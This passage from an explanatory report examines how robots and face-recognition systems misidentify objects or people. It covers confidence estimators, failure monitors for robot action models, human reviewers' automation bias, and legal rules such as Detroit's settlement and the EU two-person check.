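Zhang and colleagues get better scores without using the model's own confidence. Their software searches a collection of labelled images for cases similar to the new one in wording and appearance, then measures how often the model was right on them, giving closer matches more weight. This works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

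For example, suppose that 20% of the candidate objects in similar past cases were the target, and that the model marked 80% of the targets and 10% of the other objects as matches. When the model marks a new object, the odds that it is the target are

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10}=2$$

which is a probability of 67%. The software also reports when it has found few similar cases, because the estimate then rests on little evidence.

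The researchers tested the method on a real robot with instructions such as "pick all medical objects", in ten scenes of seven objects each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 deciding when to ask, the robot chose the wrong object in 26 of the 70 trials, and in 28 when GPT-5.1 used the researchers' perception software. Three versions of the robot that used the external confidence estimate each made between two and nine such errors. The difference is large, although the trials within a scene are not independent.

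How the robot phrased its questions may have mattered too. The simple-threshold version made nine wrong-object errors when Qwen2.5-VL wrote the questions and two when GPT-5.1 wrote them.

The method is slow. It takes 5 to 10 seconds on three powerful graphics processors to process the scene after each grasp. It also needs labelled examples, although about 1,000 images were enough to be useful. In the main robot tests, a person confirmed doubtful objects, and the researchers assumed this person was reliable.

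The benefit can disappear when the past cases differ from the new ones. On one standard test, a score for how well confidence ranked matching objects above others rose from 69.5 to 80.9 with past cases from the same dataset, but was 69.3 with cases from a robot-grasping dataset. An owner who relies on a 99% threshold would have lost the protection in the second case, though Zhang and colleagues treat the result as reassuring because the method did no obvious harm.

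The software reported less evidence when images had added noise or covered patches, as it should. But the researchers kept the choices the model had made from the clean images, so the experiment does not show that the software would detect mistakes caused by a bad view.

### Moving the camera

A robot can sometimes resolve uncertainty by moving its camera instead of asking a question. Liu and Yang compared four methods in nine real tabletop scenes, testing each method once per scene. Choosing from the first view alone gave a supported, correct answer in at most two scenes. Two methods that asked questions without moving the camera each found the right object in seven. The method that could move the camera and then ask if necessary succeeded in all nine.

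In the two scenes where asking alone failed, the requested medicine was outside the first view. In one, a robot asked about a box it could see, and the user said "Yes" although it was the wrong box. The question wrongly described a white medicine box as a black object. A question is useful only if the person understands which object the robot means and can reject all the options.

Looking first can also help an agent ask a better question. In one scene, the robot moved its camera, read the names on three medicine boxes and asked which one the user needed. The user asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems. Liu and Yang count this trial as a success, but two of the boxes held digestive medicines, so the robot might have done better to ask another question.

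In another scene, a robot that could ask about only one object at a time asked about a box with a colourful pattern. The user replied with the name of the medicine, and the robot repeated its question word for word.

Asking can take fewer steps than moving the camera. The robot needed between one and 16 extra views. It took 16 to find the volume number on one of two books with the same title, while robots that did not move settled the same case with a single question. If the owner is in the room, it may be better to ask after two or three views that reveal nothing new.

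Liu and Yang assume that what the user says agrees with what the camera shows. But an owner may say the heart tablets are in the bottle on the left, not knowing that somebody has moved it. The robot then has to decide whether to trust the owner or the camera, and Liu and Yang's experiments do not cover that case.

### Confidence while the robot is moving

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements without reporting which object it has chosen. The choice shows only in where the arm goes, so researchers estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. The robot can then stop or ask for help when that chance is low.

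Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that produce movements as tokens. Each token sets one part of the movement, such as the gripper's height or whether it closes. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and compared this average with whether the robot completed the task, in 500 simulated trials per group of tasks.

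In the models tracked over time, confidence became better calibrated until about halfway through the task, then stopped improving or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs also tended to be widest around then. At the start, the model has little evidence of how the task will go. Near the end, it may be confident about its next movement even though the task has already failed. For example, a robot that has knocked over a wine bottle can still be confident about how to move its arm back.

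This finding is hard to use directly because the researchers worked out the halfway point after each run had ended. Halfway may also be too late for a robot throwing away medicine. Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping when confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and the gripper is close to an object. In one run with a wine bottle, this rule would have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle and knocked it over. In another run, it would have interrupted a grasp that went on to succeed.

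They also reworded each instruction 20 times and averaged the confidence over the versions. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40%, but it takes more computing. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed this method at 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 milliseconds for their own method.

VLAConf measures how familiar the robot's situation is from successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. In training, every moment in those demonstrations gets a random string of $+1$s and $-1$s, and a small network learns to predict the string from the robot model's internal features. If a situation occurs $n$ times, the network's best prediction is the average of $n$ random strings, and

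$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{mean squared value of the prediction}\big]=\frac{1}{n}$$

A large output therefore means the situation was rare in successful runs. A second step uses runs with known outcomes to convert the output into a chance of success.

In simulation, VLAConf's score was good at finding failures, with an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.062. A forecast that always gave the average success rate had a better ECE, 0.017, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. Huang and colleagues then let an expert program briefly take over in the riskiest 10% of 300 runs, which raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Taking over in randomly chosen runs raised it only to 89.7%. However, they chose the riskiest runs by looking at each one from start to finish, which a working robot cannot do. The success rate was also lower, at 92.0%, when the expert took over in 30% of runs instead of 10%.

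The results on a real robot are much weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. They report Brier scores, where lower is better, for 151 runs of three tasks and conclude that the confidence remains informative. The last column below gives the score, calculated from their counts, for always forecasting the task's actual success rate.

| Task | Successful runs | VLAConf | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
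| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant forecast on any of the tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the exact success rate beforehand. But on towel folding, predicting 50% every time would have been more accurate than VLAConf.

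VLAConf also needs new examples of success and failure when conditions change. Huang and colleagues refitted the second step for each set of altered simulations before testing. Toyota Research Institute's *SAFE* (2025) is meant to depend less on the task. It learns from both successful and failed runs, and the researchers tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. It uses conformal prediction to balance the accuracy of its alarms against how early it raises them.

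These monitors may miss the most important identification mistake, which is handling the wrong object. A robot that mistakes the heart tablets for the old medicine reaches for the bottle and lifts it just as it would in a successful run. Because those movements would look familiar, VLAConf could estimate a high chance of success. This is an inference from how the method works, since Huang and colleagues did not test look-alike objects. Until someone does, a robot that handles medicine should check the label before it closes its gripper, whatever the monitor's estimate.

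## Does a human check catch the mistake?

People who review face matches catch many of the software's mistakes, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. In one realistic test, passport staff gave the wrong answer for about half of the search results they checked. Trained examiners do better. Reviewers are also less likely to repeat the software's mistake if they have not seen its answer.

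### Choosing from a list of look-alikes

Australian passport staff use face recognition to catch people who apply under a false name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with more than a million others and lists the closest matches. A staff member then decides whether any of them shows the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. Participants had 18 seconds to compare each applicant with eight search results and either pick a match or say there was none. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant.

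| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud. The review staff checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, yet did no better than untrained people, and staff with more years of service were no more accurate. Examiners missed the applicant about as often as the others, but picked the wrong person less often. White and colleagues could not tell whether this came from training, natural ability or how people end up in the job.

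Longer lists make the task harder. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks among both novices and experienced reviewers. Correct answers tended to come quickly, while people who had searched without success often ended up guessing. Argueta and colleagues report that in the Robert Williams case, Michigan's police had a list of 243 images, and the examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth.

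### Better software leaves harder mistakes

Clothier and colleagues compared lists of possible matches from older and newer face recognition software. As Argueta and colleagues describe the results, the newer software was more accurate, but its lists contained more convincing look-alikes. Reviewers using those lists picked the right person less often when he was included, and rejected the list less often when he was not.

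Stricter thresholds have a similar effect. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of passport-style photographs that four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people and three of the same person, without seeing the software's verdict. Volunteers accepted as the same person 8.5% of the different-person pairs that would pass only a loose threshold, one that wrongly matches about one in 1,000 pairs of different people. They accepted 21% of the different-person pairs that were alike enough to pass even a threshold that wrongly matches one in 100,000.

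Edakoth and colleagues report that the volunteers' detection rate fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting, which means the share of missed mistakes more than doubled. They also write that the detection rate itself fell by more than half, which doesn't match these figures.

The strict threshold is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, the loose threshold would pass about 1,000 false matches and the strict one about 10. At the volunteers' error rates, human review would leave roughly 90 mistakes in the first case and two in the second. But a reviewer's approval of any one match is weaker evidence when the threshold is strict. Volunteers accepted 67% of genuine matches, so their "same person" had a likelihood ratio of about 8 for the easier pairs and only 3 for the hardest. (The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range, which makes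 these figures pessimistic, but they also used much better photographs than police usually have.)

The algorithms were about equally accurate, but some made mistakes that people found harder to spot. Judging by the published signal detection values, volunteers accepted about 17% of the hardest false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider how easily people can spot an algorithm's mistakes. This is sensible, but each percentage is based on only three pairs of faces, so a larger test might rank the algorithms differently.

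### Seeing the verdict first

Reviewers usually know that the software has found a match before they look at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of this knowledge in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. Volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces. One group saw no labels, while the others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed that a computer or another person had made the decision. Each pair had each label for half of these volunteers, so the labels were no use as evidence.

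| Label | Accepted when the people were different | Accepted when the person was the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels made people more or less willing to say yes (the criterion, in signal detection terms) but did not measurably change how well they could tell faces apart ($d'$). Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer.

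The shift from 19% to 25% matters more than its size may suggest, because a check on false matches matters only when the software has wrongly labelled two different people "same person", and the reviewer can see that label. Someone who has to make the best single decision can reasonably lean towards a good algorithm's answer. Like a witness's agreement with a face search, though, their agreement is then not independent evidence.

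Telling people to ignore the machine's verdict does not solve this. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which labels were right 60% of the time, wrong 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Participants followed the labels even when the researchers told them not to. The paper also reports that people rely on the machine more when they are in a hurry. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports that labels also have more influence when masks hide part of the face.

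Machine advice often makes people more accurate. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that it helped people notice rare mismatches. This matters in work like passport checks, where by one estimate only about one application in 400 is fraudulent. But in five experiments in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), people helped by the software never did as well as the software alone, and they often left its errors uncorrected.

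Numerical scores have a less certain effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a surveillance image with three faces that a search had supposedly found. None of the faces belonged to the person in the image. When the researchers randomly gave the faces scores of 98, 90 and 84, participants rated the face with 98 as the most similar but were no more likely to pick it.

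In another task, the researchers replaced the scores with random life histories. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, and 26% chose a man who was supposedly in prison when the crime took place. These results don't show that histories mislead people and scores do not, because all the scores were high and the two tasks used faces of different races. In the first task, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, compared with 57% in the second.

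Professionals can be misled too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues secretly shuffled the order of fingerprint search results. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### Why combining judgements can work

In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, a trained examiner and the best algorithm together achieved perfect accuracy on a face-matching test, better than either alone. One of the researchers describes the result in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). The examiners were specialists who could take months over their decisions. They judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, and the researchers combined the two judgements afterwards.

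Suppose an examiner and an algorithm are equally good, and someone averages their ratings. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the combined $d'$ is

$$d'_{\text{combined}}=d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

If an examiner and an algorithm each have a $d'$ of 1.5, each is wrong on about 23% of pairs when the criterion is halfway between the peaks of the match and non-match distributions. If their errors are independent, combining their scores raises $d'$ to 2.1 and cuts the error rate to 14%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error rate falls only to 21%. Showing the examiner the algorithm's result first makes their errors more correlated and removes much of the benefit of combining them.

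People and algorithms seem to judge faces differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners, neural networks and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. All three groups were highly accurate, but examiners were slow and cautious with their confidence, whereas super-recognisers were fast and confident and tended to say "same person". The networks differed from both. Combining people and software that work differently is more promising than adding another reviewer who works the same way.

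### Making the check independent

Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the software's score, its ranking or anything about a candidate's past. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the software hide this information and shuffle the candidates. It could reveal the scores after the reviewer answers and log any change to that answer. They also recommend a second reviewer who does not know what the first one decided.

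A list of search results normally has no fillers, the people in a lineup who are known to be innocent. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding some, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime, so that picking one would reveal a mistake. White and colleagues suggest hiding known matches in everyday work to measure how many the staff miss. Neither team tested whether its proposal makes reviewers more accurate.

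Reviewers also need evidence of another kind, such as phone records or a receipt, because a perfect look-alike will pass any comparison of faces.

Finally, the reviewer needs the time and authority to stop any action based on a mistaken identification. At Kenwood High School, safety officials correctly cancelled the alert within minutes, but the principal reported it to police anyway. A warning about relying on the match is not enough, since police had received one in most of the known wrongful arrests, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

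The same principles suggest how an agent should ask for approval. A robot that says, "I'm 97% sure this is the old medicine. Shall I throw it away?" gives its owner the verdict first and only one candidate to consider. It would get a more independent check by showing both bottles with their labels, asking which one to throw away, and waiting for an answer. This is an inference from studies of faces and would need to be tested with agents.

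### Rules that require more than a match

Indiana police cannot hold a lineup based on a face search alone. Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) requires other evidence to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). It stops police from using a witness's agreement as the only support for a match, which is the problem Argueta and colleagues studied. But it does not set a standard for how strong the other evidence must be. This section of the law also covers only lineups, so police could still seek a warrant without holding one.

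The penalty for breaking the law is also mild. An earlier version of the bill, which the Indiana Office of Court Services summarised in February 2025, would have let courts exclude the identification if police broke the lineup rules. Under the final Indiana Code, a defendant can use the breach to support a claim of mistaken identity.

Detroit has stricter rules as a result of Williams's lawsuit. They are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the city may not weaken them for four years. Police may run face searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and the most serious home invasions. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead. Police need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before they can hold a photo lineup. An arrest requires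 more evidence than a search result and a lineup, and two commanding officers must approve it in writing.

Only witnesses who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup, which rules out people who have only watched the video, like the security contractor who picked Williams. The officer showing the photographs must not know who the suspect is, and police may not tell the witness about the face search. Every lead report must include a warning that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database.

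Some of the protections are weaker than they look. Detroit bans police from using photographs returned by a facial recognition search in lineups, but they can use a different photograph of the same person, and a look-alike will still resemble the culprit in it. Porcha Woodruff's lineup, for example, used her driving licence photograph instead of the one the search had returned.

The rules also do not require the second examiner to judge the faces before learning the first examiner's decision. Detroit police told Michigan Public that they had introduced three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). If the sign-offs were in place by February 2023, they did not prevent Woodruff's arrest that month.

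Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed since.

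If two of Edakoth's volunteers had to agree on each match and their errors were independent, they would accept about 4% of the hardest false matches, compared with 21% for one volunteer. They would also reject 55% of genuine matches, compared with 33%. But their errors may not be independent, since both may find the same look-alike convincing. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which people working in pairs gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

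The table applies each rule to cases from earlier in the report, as if it had been in force at the time.

| Case | Indiana's law | Detroit's rules | EU two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | No lineup without other evidence | No search, because shop theft is not on the list | Both reviewers might accept the look-alike |
| Woodruff | No lineup without other evidence | No lineup or arrest without independent evidence | Both reviewers might accept the look-alike |
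| Lipps | Would not prevent a warrant without a lineup | No search, because bank fraud is not on the list | Reviewers would check the face on the card, not the woman at the bank |
| Kenwood | Does not cover objects | Do not cover objects | Does not cover objects |

It is unclear how much any of these rules reduces mistaken identifications. Detroit agreed to audit its past arrests and to publish weekly counts of searches and leads, but neither measures how many mistakes the new checks catch. The police could measure this by occasionally submitting a photograph of someone known not to be in the database. Every result would be a look-alike, and the police could count how often two examiners and a supervisor approved one.
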